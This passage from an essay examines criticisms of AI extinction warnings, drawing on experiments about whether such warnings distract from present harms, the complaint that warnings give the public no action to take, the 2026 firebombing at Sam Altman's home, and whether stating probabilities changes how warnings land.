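| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
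| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms within ten years | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms within ten years | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not (p = 0.051) |
| Impact of present harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the critics, and it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The one clearly reliable change was in the opposite direction. People who had read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms. Worrying about one danger does not seem to make readers worry less about another.

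But Bender and Kayser-Bril are mainly worried about companies, journalists and governments. A minister with one day a month for AI, or a foundation with one grant to give, has to choose how to use it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open whether the warnings affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Five headlines are also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

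*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions the reasoning about institutions. It casts doubt on the idea that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, since ChatGPT could have caused both. It adds that companies are very concerned about immediate harms that could damage their brands. It concedes that executives who oppose regulation while promising to regulate themselves may distract people from present harms, but they could do that without mentioning extinction. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. In principle they can, and independent audits, for example, could address both. A critic who thinks extinction is a fantasy will still regard any time spent on it as wasted, so the complaint about distraction partly depends on the one about whether the claims are true.

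### "So what do we do about it?"

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, accuses Coxon of leaving the public anxious with nothing they can do about it. A friend who reports on the arts had asked Forlini what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse", and she could not find an answer in Coxon's post. He named no project to shut down, no executive who should resign and no law to pass. She also wanted evidence, such as emails showing that managers had ignored a warning. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that the result would be "terrible policy".

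This is a fair description of the post, whose main request was to other researchers. Coxon said more in interviews. The Daily Wire, which did not welcome his proposals, reports that he wanted governments to regulate AI nationally and internationally and to slow its development. An arts reporter could at least ask a member of Congress to support those measures.

People who demand documents from Coxon partly misunderstand his claim. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make companies do so. There may be no documents showing something that has not happened yet, so an investigator could find no misconduct even if the danger he described was real. He could still have given more examples of the competitive pressure, which would have helped outsiders judge how close the companies were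 to giving in to it.

Forlini does credit him with giving up his shares and making it easier for colleagues to speak, and she thinks a more specific post might already have led to changes. Her criticism hardly applies to the advocates who start from policy. MIRI's proposed freeze may be a bad idea, but people can act on the warning by supporting it.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The most serious accusation is that predictions of extinction encourage violence. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It landed on a metal gate and started a small fire, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The U.S. Attorney's Office, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), alleges that a 20-year-old Texan had travelled there to kill Altman, and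 that after the attack he went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police found him with kerosene and a document that called for killing AI executives and investors. According to the criminal complaint, the document also discussed "our impending extinction".

The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's CEO faces federal charges and a state charge of attempted murder, to which he has pleaded not guilty. At a hearing in July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The case had not yet gone to trial.

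The suspect's writings suggest that fear of AI was at least part of the motive. *On AI Doom* reports that he had published a post about near-certain extinction a few months earlier. KRDO reports that he had also talked to podcast hosts about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. He belonged to a public chat server run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he posted 34 messages in about two years, none explicitly calling for violence, and had no role in the group. He asked on the forum of a separate group, Stop AI, whether talking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he stopped posting there after somebody told him it would.

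Advocates condemned the attack immediately, and PauseAI did so "unequivocally". Critics still held them partly responsible. Wright reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the attack "the logical outcome" of the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter against AI panic, said that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even if nobody calls for violence (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

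Some critics even argue that anybody who really believed in extinction would have to support violence. The AI Daily Brief summarises one such essay, which asks what moral framework would permit someone facing that threat to write only op-eds. Soares replied that "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz says violence would be immoral even if it worked, and that nothing would hurt the cause more. Even someone who weighed only the consequences would have to ask how much an attack reduces the risk. Killing one executive would leave every AI company running and turn the public against the people calling for a treaty, so a higher p(doom) doesn't make it a better plan.

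This answers the logical argument, but Weiss-Blatt's concern is about people who are not reasoning well. If 100 million people read a warning and it leads one of them to attack someone, the effect is too small for any experiment to detect, but somebody may still die. The same is true of warnings about abortion, immigration or climate change. A single case can't establish cause either. Mowshowitz notes that nobody knows whether rhetoric on PauseAI's server influenced the suspect or whether he went there because of fears he already had.

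PauseAI argues that peaceful groups make violence less likely, because the alternative is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, partly agrees. He told Goldman that ignoring people's concerns breeds resentment, and that the Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers, turned to violence after nobody listened to them. Stop AI's history shows the limits of this argument. In November 2025 OpenAI told its staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that a cofounder of the group had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. He had allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. The group says it removed him that year.

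Wright's position seems about right. He doesn't hold speakers morally responsible for acts they neither intended nor endorsed, but thinks they should ask whether their words make such acts more likely. Mowshowitz wants advocates to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", even if they think it accurate, and to stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves. He considers it entirely acceptable to state a p(doom), or to say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, provided the speaker believes it. These are claims about what will happen, and they don't make any particular person a target.

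### What a number changes

Speakers who leave out the probability still face these accusations. The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 contained no number, yet the following month *Nature* said in an editorial that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Price quotes and criticises the editorial. After the attack on Altman's home, The Dossier cited the Center's statement as part of the campaign by "AI Doomers".

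A number makes some of the accusations easier to test. If Hubinger says "more than 10%", a critic who thinks the evidence supports 0.1% can say that he is exaggerating a hundredfold and ask for his reasons. Saying only that AI "could" cause a catastrophe is easier to defend, since hardly anyone can show that one is impossible, but it sets no upper limit on how frightened the listener should be. A frightened listener can infer from "10% to 20%" that the speaker expects humanity to survive, but not from "more than 10%", which also sets no upper limit.

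The drawback of stating a number is that people can easily repeat it without its context. Hubinger's qualification about current models got far less attention than his 10%, and a number is also a short slogan for anyone who wants to advertise the power of AI. Including a number makes little difference to whether a warning distracts people from present harms or gives them something to do. There is also no evidence that percentages are more likely than words to provoke violence. The phrase in the criminal complaint was "our impending extinction", which contains no percentage and is more extreme than any estimate Hinton has given.

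The warnings are all alarming, but a warning is fear-mongering only when the speaker claims more than they believe or does not care whether the claim is true. Wanting to alarm people isn't enough. Hinton says openly that he uses his number to convey how serious the danger is, much as somebody who shouts "fire" wants people to leave the building. Coxon accused his colleagues of the opposite of fear-mongering, since he said they sounded calmer in public than in private. Paul Christiano also avoided exaggeration in 2023, when he corrected a tweet that made his estimate sound worse than it was.

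Campaigners have sometimes been less careful than the researchers they quote. The headlines of Care2's petition and the Center for AI Safety's press release both overstated what the experts had said, though only one included a number.
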